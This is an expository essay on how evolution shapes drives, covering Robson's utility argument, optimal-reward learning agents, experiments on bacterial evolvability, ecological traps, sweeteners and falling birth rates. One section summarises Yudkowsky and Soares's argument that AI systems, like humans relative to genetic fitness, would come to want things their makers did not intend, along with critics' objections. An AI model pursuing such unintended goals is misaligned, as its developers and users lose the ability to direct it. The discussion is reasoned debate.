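The economist Arthur Robson reached a similar conclusion. Economists usually assume that people have preferences, which they describe with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) asks why evolution would produce a utility function when it could have built in the right actions. He answers that utility lets an individual respond well to new or complicated choices.

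In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) models an individual that repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble yields some amount of food or other consumption. Each rate of consumption leads to a certain expected number of offspring, and the individual has inherited a utility function that scores consumption by that number. Robson shows that a simple rule of thumb based on this function is enough for evolutionary success, whatever the odds, and needs no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that succeeds for all possible odds must behave as if it contained this utility function.

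Robson argues that an animal can't learn which gamble produces more offspring by counting its own, because it has too few. Suppose that a season at one feeding ground gives an animal a 30% chance of raising a young one, and a season at another gives it a 20% chance. If the animal spends ten seasons at each, there is about a 40% chance that the worse ground will produce at least as many young as the better one. By then the animal may be too old to use what it has learned. It eats thousands of meals in that time, so it can compare the grounds much sooner by how well it feeds. In effect, the inherited value of food replaces one animal's experience with that of many ancestors.

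Robson compares this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and adds up points for the pieces and the position. The points can be set by analysing many complete games, so that they reflect how much each piece usually contributes to winning. Food contributes to producing offspring in roughly the way a rook contributes to winning.

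Utility also reduces the amount of information an animal must inherit. With 100 foods there are 4,950 pairs, and a genome that specified the right choice for each pair would need 4,950 instructions. A genome that gave each food a value would need only 100 instructions, plus a way to compare two values.

Animals can handle the kind of choice Robson describes. In a 1978 experiment, the biologists John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor let great tits choose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the most food they could have gotten with any strategy.

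Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe the same arrangement as a division of knowledge, like the one between the mouse's inherited taste for fat and what it learned about the hedge. In the boxes task, the reward reflects the usefulness of opening boxes, and the agent learns which corners the boxes are in.

Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other work on evolution, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Robson's model also allows only the odds to be new. They can be entirely unfamiliar, but a given amount of consumption must still produce as many offspring as it did in the past. His individuals can therefore cope with a new orchard, but not with mismatch, such as a food that tastes rich but does nothing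 for reproduction.

### Learners that are hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, use the optimal reward framework to ask why people soon get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with what they want. These habits make people unhappy, so it is puzzling that evolution left them in place. The researchers gave Q-learning agents a reward with three parts:

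f = w₁ × Objective + w₂ × Expect + w₃ × Compare

Objective is the reward from the task itself. Expect is that reward minus the agent's current Q for the action, so it shrinks as the agent comes to expect a good result. Compare is the reward relative to a level the agent aspires to. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the researchers searched for the weights that maximised objective reward over a lifetime.

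Suppose an agent expects 0.2 units of food from a patch and aspires to 3, but finds 1. Expect is 0.8 on the first visit and falls to zero once the agent's estimate reaches 1. Compare stays at 1 − 3 = −2 however often the agent returns. If Compare has enough weight, the agent soon rates the patch below places it has never tried and leaves to look for something better. The mild penalty for hunger in the boxes task encouraged exploration in much the same way.

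Agents with these extra parts received less subjective reward, but they learned faster and did significantly better than standard agents in a wide range of environments. The benefits were large where rewards were rare or changed over time. But the agents did worse when the aspiration level was too high. When many options were nearly alike, they gained nothing and were permanently dissatisfied.

The simulations suggest why selection might have favoured discontent in people, but they do not show that it did. Q-learning explores poorly when rewards are rare, and the extra parts of the reward compensate for this. A person who can plan and reason may need less extra reward to explore, so the argument depends on how closely human learning resembles Q-learning.

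### New to the agent but not to the search

When food came late in the boxes task, the second half of life was new to every agent. It had never eaten, and nothing in its experience suggested that the boxes would one day contain food. But food had arrived at step 10,000 in every life the researchers used to score candidate rewards, and the reward for opening boxes won because of what happened after that. There were only six layouts, so those were not new to the search either. Each agent was like a lamb facing its first winter with drives that had been selected over many earlier winters.

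The bird's taste for novelty is more general, since it refers to neither worms nor corridors, and it might well help in a differently shaped world. Singh and colleagues did not test this, because they scored the reward in the same grid, with the same rule for where the next worm would appear. The search for rewards has since become a research area, one of six that *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) surveys. Some later experiments test the resulting rewards on tasks that the search never used.

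If the researchers had ended each life at step 10,000, all 54,000 candidates would have scored zero, and the search could not have selected for opening boxes. If opening an empty box had kept food from ever appearing in it, the winning reward would have taught agents to ruin their food supply before they had eaten anything.

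## Bacteria selected to switch between two environments

Selection gave these bacteria a short stretch of DNA that mutates far more often than the rest of the genome. The bacteria have no drives and do not learn, but they provide a direct test of whether selection can prepare a lineage for a future change, which the experiments on rats, monkeys and chicks could not provide.

According to Pelabon and colleagues (2025), biologists have recognised since the 1990s that they need to explain evolvability, because natural selection depends on the kind and amount of heritable variation available. Experiments with microbes had already shown that selection can favour a higher mutation rate, which produces more variants of every sort. Biologists disagreed more about whether selection could bias mutations towards useful changes, since no variant can spread because of a future benefit.

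### A forced alternation

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey made lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternate between two types of cell. One type produces large amounts of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of still broth, while the other produces no cellulose. Each type creates conditions that favour the other. A mat favours mutants that don't make cellulose, and these mutants use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours cells that can live at the surface.

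Each lineage began with mat-forming cells in a glass tube. After six days the researchers spread a diluted sample on an agar plate, where mat-formers and cells without cellulose form colonies that look different. They used one colony without cellulose to start a fresh tube, waited three days, and looked for mat-formers. Every tube started from a single colony of the type not being selected, so a lineage could reach the selected type only through a new mutation.

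If the plate showed no colony of the required type, the researchers declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage from the same group. They ran four groups of eight lineages, which they called metapopulations A to D. The experiment took three years.

In both A and C, a lineage that had lost the use of a DNA repair gene took over the group. Genome-wide mutation rates rose to about 300 times their previous level in A and 350 times in C. Biologists call such strains mutators. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* explains that the faulty repair genes spread along with the useful mutations they help produce, but that mutators also accumulate damaging mutations and eventually become worse at competing and at colonising new environments.

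Metapopulation D died out at the 48th transition, when none of its lineages produced the required type, even on a second attempt.

In B, the mutation rate across the genome did not change. Over 80 transitions, the researchers traced 548 mutations in 84 genes. At first the lineages switched type through mutations in many different genes, but one regulatory gene gradually became the main target and eventually accounted for 59% of all switches. Most of the mutations in this gene added or removed copies of a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC. Once such changes were common, extinctions fell from 26% of lineages per transition to 10%.

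### How seven letters became a switch

The gene's protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so a cell with a working protein makes no cellulose. If a mutation disables the protein, the molecule builds up and the cell becomes a mat-former.

The two strands of DNA sometimes come apart and rejoin. If a short sequence occurs twice close together, one strand can pair with the wrong copy, and the cell may then duplicate or delete the letters in between. Geneticists call this slipped-strand mispairing. In the ancestor, the relevant part of the gene read

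GGTG CCC GGTG

Here GGTG occurs twice, with CCC between. A slip from one GGTG to the other makes the cell copy seven letters a second time, which gives

GGTGCCC GGTGCCC GGTG

Cells read genes three letters at a time. Because seven is not a multiple of three, the seven-letter insertion shifts every later group of three. The cell then can't make a working protein from the gene, and it becomes a mat-former.

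The gene now contains two copies of the seven letters side by side, which makes another slip more likely. A slip that removes the extra copy restores the original gene. A slip that adds two more copies also works, because the gene then has 21 extra letters, or seven groups of three, and the cell reads the rest normally. In metapopulation B, lineages corrected the gene by losing the extra copy 86 times and gaining two more copies three times.

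Each additional copy gives the strands more places to mispair. With one extra copy, the gene mutated this way about 450 times as often as in the ancestor, and with five extra copies, more than 10,000 times as often. Cells that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next transition as cells that had switched by any other mutation (confidence interval 1.8 to 12.9).

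Earlier mutations had made this more likely. Before it spread, the successful lineage had acquired 24 mutations in or just before the gene, each of which switched the cell type. Some weakened the protein, and others compensated by making the cell transcribe the gene more often (transcription is the first step in making a protein). By the end, transcription was 30 times higher than in the ancestor. Frequent transcription makes mutations in a gene more likely, and the rate of slips had tripled before the lineage carried any extra copy.

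### Selection among lineages

Suppose that two cells in the same tube become mat-formers, one by gaining seven letters in the gene and the other by losing a large piece of it. Selection within the tube does not favour the cell whose mutation is easier to reverse. The difference matters only at the next transition, when descendants of the first cell can restore the gene with a single copying slip, but descendants of the second need another way to stop forming mats. Some lineages in the experiment did damage the gene beyond repair, and they died out.

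When a lineage died, a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it and inherited whatever had made the survivor good at switching. The lineages themselves therefore met Lewontin's conditions for selection, since they differed, some left more copies than others, and the copies inherited the differences. Without the replacements, all four metapopulations would have died out early.

In metapopulation B, each mutation that led towards the repeat also produced the cell type needed at the time, so selection among cells could favour it immediately. Selection among lineages could then favour its effect on later mutations. Sceptics about the evolution of evolvability have usually assumed instead that a mutation that makes future adaptation easier has no immediate benefit, or reduces fitness, and so tends to disappear before it becomes useful.

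*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review, takes the experiment as proof that evolvability can itself evolve and is not merely a by-product. Metapopulation B supports this, but by-products also played a part, since the increase in transcription spread because it switched the cell type, not because it made the gene more mutable. The local mechanism evolved in only one of four groups, which is too few to estimate how often it would evolve again.

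The same review describes a case in which greater evolvability does look like a by-product. Researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection, then selected for a new colour. The strongly selected proteins folded and tolerated mutations better, so they evolved the new colour faster, although nobody had selected them for the ability to change colour.

### A faster schedule

The main experiment gave each lineage enough cells and enough days to switch fairly reliably without an extreme mutation rate. Every lineage that had gained extra copies of the repeat went back to a single copy from time to time. Barnett and colleagues therefore started 32 new lineages from one genotype with a single extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller, and required a switch every 24 hours.

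Most lineages survived the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died out at the next switch. The lineages that lasted descended from those that had gained copies instead. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had sixteen.

The researchers had changed two things at once, and partway through they also began requiring at least five colonies of the right type. Small populations contain fewer mutants, so the result doesn't show how much of the change the faster schedule caused. It does show that the repeat could adjust within days to demands its lineage had never faced, though the two cell types were still the same.

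Fast switching also had a benefit the researchers had not expected. A lineage that switches early has more time to adapt to other features of the tube before the next transition. During the six-day phase, 21% of the switches made through the repeat came with a further mutation, compared with 6% of other switches. Some of these further mutations improved growth, and in one lineage two of them together raised the mat-formers' fitness by about 40%.

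### New goals made from old parts

The bacteria only had to return to types their ancestors had been. Simulations can test whether a similar history helps with targets a lineage has never met.

The simulated circuits of Parter and colleagues had to compute functions such as

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The goal changed every 20 generations, for instance by replacing one XOR with EQ, which is true when both inputs are the same. After a few thousand generations, the circuits often adapted to a change within one generation, with only one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved under a constant goal needed about twelve times as many generations.

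The researchers then mixed equal numbers from both histories and gave them a goal that combined familiar parts in a new way. Descendants of the populations with changing goals took over in about 75% of runs with circuits and 68% of runs with simulated RNA. Circuits with this history also had an advantage when one part of the goal was new, but RNA did not. When the new goal was a random function, a history of changing goals did not help.

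The adaptable circuits usually contained more components than the task required. When the goal stopped changing and there was even slight selection for smaller circuits, their readiness to adapt declined within a few tens of generations, much as the Galápagos iguanas lost their wariness where there were no predators.

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used computer programs that copy themselves and compete for space. Two environments rewarded different sets of logical tasks. After about 30,000 generations, the researchers examined more than three million variants of each successful program, all one or two mutations away from it. When the environment had switched about every 30 generations, a typical program had around 45,800 variants perfectly suited to the other environment, compared with one or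 none for a typical program from a constant environment.

These variants did not help in an environment with 127 unrelated tasks, where programs from the switching environments acquired tasks no faster than the rest. In another version of the experiment, the mutation rate could also evolve, and it stayed high in environments that switched every 30 generations. Descendants of those programs acquired about 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor. When the researchers transferred the evolved mutation rates to programs from the first version, the differences between regimes appeared in those programs too. Biased mutations therefore helped in environments the lineage had already encountered, while a higher overall mutation rate helped in unfamiliar ones. This fits the results for random goals in the circuit simulations, but Kumawat and colleagues did not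 test new combinations of old tasks.

Most such studies use a single pair of environments, and the choice of pair can matter a lot. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, evolved simulated gene networks in 105 pairs of environments, with each environment requiring the networks to grow a particular pattern. In the 15 pairs studied most closely, only two populations became steadily better at producing improved offspring after a switch. In two other pairs, the networks evolved to grow either pattern depending on the starting signal, without new mutations, and some of them also grew the correct pattern from signals they had never met. In many pairs, evolvability did not increase by any of the researchers' measures. Sometimes adapting to one environment left a population worse placed for the other than a random starting population. Regular alternation is therefore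 not enough to increase evolvability, and the two cell types in the bacterial experiment may have been a favourable pair.

How often the environment changes also affects whether mutation is the best response. In *Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells*, simulated cells adapted through mutation when the environment changed once every thousand generations. When it changed most often, the lineages that relied on mutation disappeared, and successful cells adjusted by regulating their genes. Some lineages moved from mutation to regulation, but none moved the other way. Gene regulation lets a cell respond to a change within its own lifetime rather than through mutant descendants, much as learning does for an animal.

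### The comparison with machine learning

*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory (2016)* proposes that evolvability is to evolution as generalisation is to learning. A program generalises when it does well on examples outside its training data, such as a handwritten seven it has not seen before.

Kouvaris and colleagues tested this comparison by measuring two errors in their simulated gene networks. They compared the forms a network tended to produce with the three targets the population had met (the training error) and with the whole class of eight (the test error). Both errors fell at first. Later the training error kept falling while the test error rose, as happens when a machine-learning model over-fits.

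The speed of switching affected the result, as the learning rate does in machine learning. When the target switched every two generations, the networks settled on a compromise that matched none of the targets. When it switched every four million generations, they produced only the first target. At intermediate speeds they produced all three targets and, less often, three other members of the class. They did not produce all eight members at any speed.

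Noise in the targets only delayed over-fitting. Penalties on the connections between genes worked better. In machine learning, an L2 penalty shrinks every connection by the same proportion, so strengths of 1 and 0.1 might fall to 0.9 and 0.09, and the weak connection never disappears. An L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from each, which would leave 0.9 and 0 and remove the weak connection. Only the L1 penalty led the networks to produce the entire class, because it removed links between features that had occurred together in the three targets only by chance. When the penalty was too strong, the networks learned nothing useful.

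In living cells, the burden of making and maintaining gene regulation might act as such a penalty. But the researchers could try different penalty strengths and see which gave the lowest test error. Natural selection has no test set, so a lineage would get a helpful level of burden or noise only by luck, or through competition between lineages that differ in how well they cope with change.

### Spreading risk and the claim of foresight

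A lineage can also survive unpredictable changes by bet-hedging, in which a single genotype produces offspring suited to different conditions. Some desert plants, for example, produce seeds that don't all germinate in the same year. Suppose a seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed simply survives. If every seed germinates, the first dry year wipes out the lineage. If half germinate, the number of seeds is multiplied by 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one. Over one wet year and one dry year, the number of seeds grows by a factor of 1.25.

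If a plant could predict the weather, all its seeds would germinate in the wet year and stay dormant in the dry one, so it would grow by a factor of 4 over the same two years. The bet-hedging plant gives up most of that growth because it must prepare for both kinds of year at once.

The bacterial repeat lies somewhere between these plants. It makes a particular useful change more likely, and it exists because that change was useful many times before. But it does not make the change more likely when it is needed. Cells with many copies keep switching type whatever the conditions, so the timing works like a hedge. Unlike in ordinary bet-hedging, each switch is a mutation, which the cell's descendants inherit until another slip reverses it.

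A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), summarised the work as "Adaptation with foresight" and claimed that the results challenge the view that evolution lacks foresight. Paul Rainey, the study's senior author, said more cautiously in the same release that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". A statement in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025) likewise describes mechanisms that only "seem to confer evolutionary foresight".

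Barnett and colleagues say that the same challenges must recur, which makes the result much less mysterious. The bacteria met the same two demands dozens of times, and lineages that couldn't meet them died. The cells therefore faced demands that were new to them as individuals but that their lineage had met many times, and only the faster schedule was new to the lineage. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and think that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature.

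Disease-causing bacteria are the most likely natural example. Many have contingency loci, places in the genome where short repeats mutate often and switch genes on or off. These genes affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings, and the resulting variety helps some of the bacteria survive the host's immune response. New infections often start from only a few cells, so the bacteria have to keep recreating this variety. The paper adds that several such loci could prepare a lineage for less familiar conditions. Ten independent two-setting switches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, some of which no ancestor may have needed. That would resemble the simulated circuits' success with new combinations of old parts, but the experiment followed only one such locus and did not test this possibility.

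Switching between the two types of cell would not help against an antibiotic that killed both. The mutators in A and C might then have had the advantage, despite the damage that accumulates in their genomes. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* describes a study which found that high-level resistance to antimicrobial drugs was associated with mutators in long-term lung infections in people with cystic fibrosis.

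## Sweeteners, contraception and falling birth rates

The bacteria survived because their surroundings kept returning to the same two states. Inherited drives can fail when something that stayed constant throughout a lineage's history changes. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards short-wavelength light, such as blue and violet, and away from tall dark shapes. Before electric light, this led them to the water, because the open horizon over the sea was usually brighter at night than the dunes behind the beach. On a beach lined with hotels, artificial light can lead them inland instead, for example to a car park.

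### Hatchlings that crawl inland

McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, measured how often this happens on a built-up stretch of the Florida coast. Surveyors checked the beaches for tracks every morning of the nesting season from 2018 to 2023. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 loggerhead nests, and at 377 of these (36%) at least five crawled the wrong way. In the affected nests, an average of 54% of the hatchlings did so. Only 39% of the disoriented hatchlings reached the water, and 6% ended up on roads or in car parks. More nests were affected on nights with little moonlight, when artificial lights stand out more.

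The survey did not include an unlit beach for comparison, and the surveyors had to estimate numbers where people or weather had blurred the tracks. An experiment with another species gives stronger evidence that light is the cause. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* describes how researchers attached transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings and exposed half of them to artificial light as they swam out to sea. Among those exposed, 88% of the tracks pointed towards the light, and the hatchlings took 23% longer to leave the area, which probably gave predators more time to catch them.

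A mating drive can go wrong in a similar way. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that males of one Australian beetle species tried to mate with beer bottles, perhaps because the glass's colour and shiny bumps resembled a female. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), the researchers put four bottles on open ground and saw six males mount them. None of the beetles left until the researchers removed them. One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

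### Ecological traps

An "ecological trap" is a habitat that animals prefer even though they would survive or reproduce better in another one nearby. Some aquatic insects look for water by the polarised light it reflects. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes how they lay their eggs on roads and buildings that reflect this light more strongly than streams do, and the eggs die. A trap can also do harm without killing. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* gives the example of red-backed shrikes in northwest Europe, which prefer open farmland to nearby forest, where they would raise more young.

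A trap can be worse for a population than choosing at random. Suppose that each bird in a field leaves 0.8 young that survive to breed, and each bird in a wood leaves 1.5. If the birds settled at random, half in each, they would average 1.15 young and the population would grow. If 90% of them prefer the field, the average is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

and the population shrinks by 13% each generation.

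Whether the birds escape depends on where their preference comes from. *Trapped by habitat choice* reports that traps can be very stable when genes fix the preference, and less stable when animals come to prefer the kind of place they grew up in. In the example, 10% of the birds first settle in the wood by mistake. If every young bird then settles where it hatched, that share rises to 17%, 28% and then 42%, and the population begins to grow again.

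Learning can help too, but only if the animal gets a second try. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal only one chance in its life, and that selection is often too slow to keep up with changes people make. A turtle hatchling, for example, crawls to the sea only once. Turtles also take decades to mature, so only a few generations have lived with electric light.

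Learning from others can make a trap worse. According to *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss in a coral reef fish*, young fish settle on dead coral because adults already live there, though they would otherwise rarely choose it.

### Sweetness without energy

A taste for sweetness was once useful because sweet foods usually contained energy, and people who got more energy usually had more surviving children. A sweetener such as sucralose activates the receptors for sweetness but supplies almost no energy. Cheap sugar supplies plenty, but most people in rich countries already get more energy than they need, so eating more sugar no longer leads to more surviving children.

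Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss taste in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book warning against building AI systems far more capable than people. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, explains the taste for sweet food much as Hubinger and colleagues explain other drives. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, and a sweet taste was easier to connect to reward than the idea of a healthy diet. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that tasty food and healthy food differed little until people could make Oreos.

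Mice also inherit a check on food that works through the gut rather than taste. In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Mice without working receptors for sweetness also learned to prefer sugar. The researchers traced this preference to a pathway from the gut to the brain that responds to sugar but not to the sweetener. A mouse can therefore detect that a sweet drink contains no sugar, but only after drinking some.

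The same pathway does not protect against eating too much sugar, because it makes sugar more attractive. Sucralose is a new substance, but it tastes sweet, so it triggers the drive for sugar without supplying any. This does not necessarily lower the drinker's fitness. A person who has a diet drink instead of a sugary one may be healthier for it, at least for a while, although the World Health Organization's 2023 guideline found no long-term benefit for body fat.

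### The argument that evolution failed

Contraception separates sex from conception much as a sweetener separates sweetness from energy. People still desire and enjoy sex, but they can choose whether it leads to a pregnancy. Yudkowsky used this example years before the book, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagined creatures designed to care only about their genes, who would have sex only to reproduce.

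The fuller argument in the book and its supplements has five steps:

1. Natural selection made genes common for one reason, which is that they left more copies.
2. The resulting animals wanted other things. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to spread its genes would need to understand winter, food and mating, and squirrels needed the nuts long before any of them could have had such a brain. An urge to bury nuts was much easier to produce.
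3. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand reproduction, but they went on wanting food, sex, love and fame.
4. Technology then gave people ways to get some of these things without reproducing, and people used them.
5. As technology improves, people will find more such ways, so what they want will move even further from what selection favoured.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI system would similarly come to want things its makers did not intend. They do not think people should care more about their genes, and they are glad that selection happened to produce creatures capable of love.

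There are three separate claims here: that human drives differ from fitness, that this difference lowers the number of births today, and that the difference will grow as people become more powerful. Each rests on a different kind of evidence, and human drives could differ from fitness even if the birth rate were rising.

### Children, genes and status

Sperm and egg donation is the best evidence that people do not simply want to spread their genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, whereas people who wanted as many descendants as possible would pay to donate. They also note that most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children.

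dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children, a total that very few men in history can have reached by ordinary means. A court in The Hague, which ordered him to stop in 2023, put the number at 550 or more. Few men could copy him, since Dutch guidelines allow each donor about 25 children and there are only so many women who want donated sperm. Donating eggs is also much harder than donating sperm, because it requires hormone injections and a minor operation. But even within the guidelines, a man with two children could raise his total to 27, and hardly anyone tries.

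Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that this standard is too strict. In his view, a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted something very close to fitness, even though nobody had defined the term. He sees the same wish in the old nobility's concern with bloodlines.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this sort of objection with a thought experiment. Suppose doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery that made the child immune to every disease and left its personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually accept the treatment, which would show that parents want healthy children, whatever molecules their cells contain.

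That seems right about many parents, but nobody has been able to offer them the choice, and the choices people do make are mixed. Some adopt, which suggests that they want a child more than they want to pass on their genes. Others go through years of fertility treatment to have a biological child. The wish for children is evidently a strong drive in its own right, and for some people it includes wanting the child to be genetically related to them.

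Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, objects to a different part of the argument. If genes could attach rewards only to simple sensations, such as a sweet taste, people should not be able to inherit a lasting desire for anything abstract. Yet many people work for years to gain status, and recognise it in forms as different as military rank and reputation on an internet forum. Tyre contrasts this with sexual attraction. A man who learns that a beautiful woman is infertile usually finds her just as attractive, so his desire seems to depend more on her appearance than on the fertility it once indicated.

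There is good evidence that status matters to people almost everywhere and that high status used to bring more children. The Max Planck Society's *Cooperation with high status individuals may increase one's own status* (2019) calls status a central human motivation and describes a long-term study of an Amazonian community where people chose cooperation partners partly by status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found that men of higher status had more children, though the correlation was modest (about 0.19).

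Byrnes's Approval Reward would explain Tyre's observation without an inherited concept of status. If people inherit a pleasure in being liked, they can learn which achievements get them liked where they live. The same person may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and also dream of being a film star, without connecting the two. People also put great effort into levelling up video game characters, which does little for their standing elsewhere. Tyre has since called his original post badly written and agreed that selection did not make people want fitness, but he maintains that selection can produce drives for more abstract things than he once believed.

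This weakens the explanation for why people do not care about fitness, but not the claim that they don't. Status was itself a proxy for reproductive success. *dynomight* made up scores out of ten for how strongly modern people still pursue seven goals that once helped their ancestors reproduce, giving status ten and parenting seven. The drive for status can work just as it always did and still lead to fewer children if people gain status by spending their twenties studying.

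### Whether the difference lowers births

The usual measure of fertility is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she had them at the current rate for each age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the global figure at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries it was below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable without migration. Official figures for 2024 were just under 1.6 in the United States and 0.75 in South Korea. The measure falls temporarily when women have their children later, but this delay cannot explain a rate that stays below 2.1 for decades.

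Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, thinks contraception is a poor example of inherited drives no longer matching fitness. Sexual desire was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies unless somebody wants to look after it. Long before the pill, parents limited their families through infanticide and neglect, including in some hunter-gatherer societies. Cannell also notes that forms of condom are thousands of years old and that many peoples knew of contraceptive herbs.

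Sotala adds, drawing on the anthropology of childhood, that family size has long varied with the economic value of children. Foragers have fewer children than farmers because their children are a burden for years, while farmers can put theirs to work. On this view, people inherited many desires along with a way of weighing them, and a modern city couple weighs them much as foragers did. In a 2022 survey Sotala cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so most had not lost interest in having them.

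A critic of Sotala's argument points out, however, that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception. Contraception spares a woman a long and dangerous pregnancy, and it lets a couple decide before there is a baby they may become attached to. The ancient methods show that people have always weighed children against other things, but not that this weighing still produces as many descendants as it could.

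A forager who spaces her births may end up with more surviving children, because she can feed and carry each of them. If small modern families worked the same way, parents who had fewer children would have more descendants in the long run. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They followed the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. The descendants of people who had few children were better educated and earned more, down to the great-grandchildren, but there were fewer of them.

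This is strong evidence that drives that differ from fitness now lead to fewer births, at least in Sweden. It also fits Sotala's view that people are still weighing the same desires. Nearly the same desires may now have very different consequences, which is also how mismatch works in turtles.

Cannell's main reply is that, despite all this, humans have been very successful overall. There are more than eight billion people and, at most, a few hundred thousand of any other species of great ape. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out.

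Critics answer that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more young than non-carriers but also harms every animal in the population, and this harm reduces everyone's number of young by 20% once all animals carry the gene. Carriers always have more young than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to the whole population. Each animal then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many young as before, and a population that used to be stable shrinks. Cannell replies that groups with fewer such genes would outcompete the others, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

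Cannell is right that human intelligence has not led to extinction, and anyone who claims it has already been a disaster for human genes has to explain why there are eight billion people. But the population grew so large mainly because farming, sanitation and medicine kept more people alive, and a large population can coexist with little interest in having more children. Cattle do even better than humans by total body mass, as one commenter on Cannell's post observed, but that is because people breed them. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, since we know of only one species that has built cities.

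### Whether the difference will grow

Low fertility does not stop selection. As long as partly inherited traits lead some people to have more children than others, those traits become more common. Project Syndicate's *Human Change We Can Believe In* (2012) describes how researchers have used family trees and centuries of church and health records to detect selection in recent human populations. Selection can produce slight genetic changes within a few generations.

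One such study used the church records of Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec. Milot and colleagues (2011) found that women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, and attributed much of this to genetic change. Starting earlier gave these women larger families. However, they lived before modern contraception, and the effects of genes are hard to separate completely from those of customs that mothers pass on to their daughters. Kong and colleagues (2017) studied the DNA of Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Genetic variants associated with longer education had become slightly rarer, because people who carried more of them had fewer children.

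Selection may therefore reverse the fall in births. Where contraception is reliable, a stronger sex drive adds few births, while a stronger wish for babies can still add many. A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 900 women in a population have 1.4 children each and 100 have three. Suppose also that half the children are daughters, and that all the daughters survive and have as many children as their mothers did.

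| Generation | Women from small families | Women from large families | Total | Average children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 630 | 150 | 780 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 441 | 225 | 666 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 309 | 338 | 646 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 216 | 506 | 722 | 2.52 |

The population falls by about a third over three generations and then grows again. Real daughters resemble their mothers much less closely than this calculation assumes, so any recovery would be slower. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, Collins and Page (2019) put a more realistic degree of inheritance into population forecasts. The United Nations assumed that fertility in countries where families are already small would settle around a long-term level. In Collins and Page's model it tends to rise instead, because people from large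 families make up a growing share of the population.

Such a recovery depends on children keeping their parents' habits. In the example, if more than a third of the daughters from large families chose small ones, the group with large families would shrink too. Birth rates have fallen in many countries within a single lifetime, much faster than genes could have changed, so culture can overwhelm an inherited tendency for a while. Culture can also push birth rates up, and dynomight thinks they would be even lower if parents did not raise their children to value having families.

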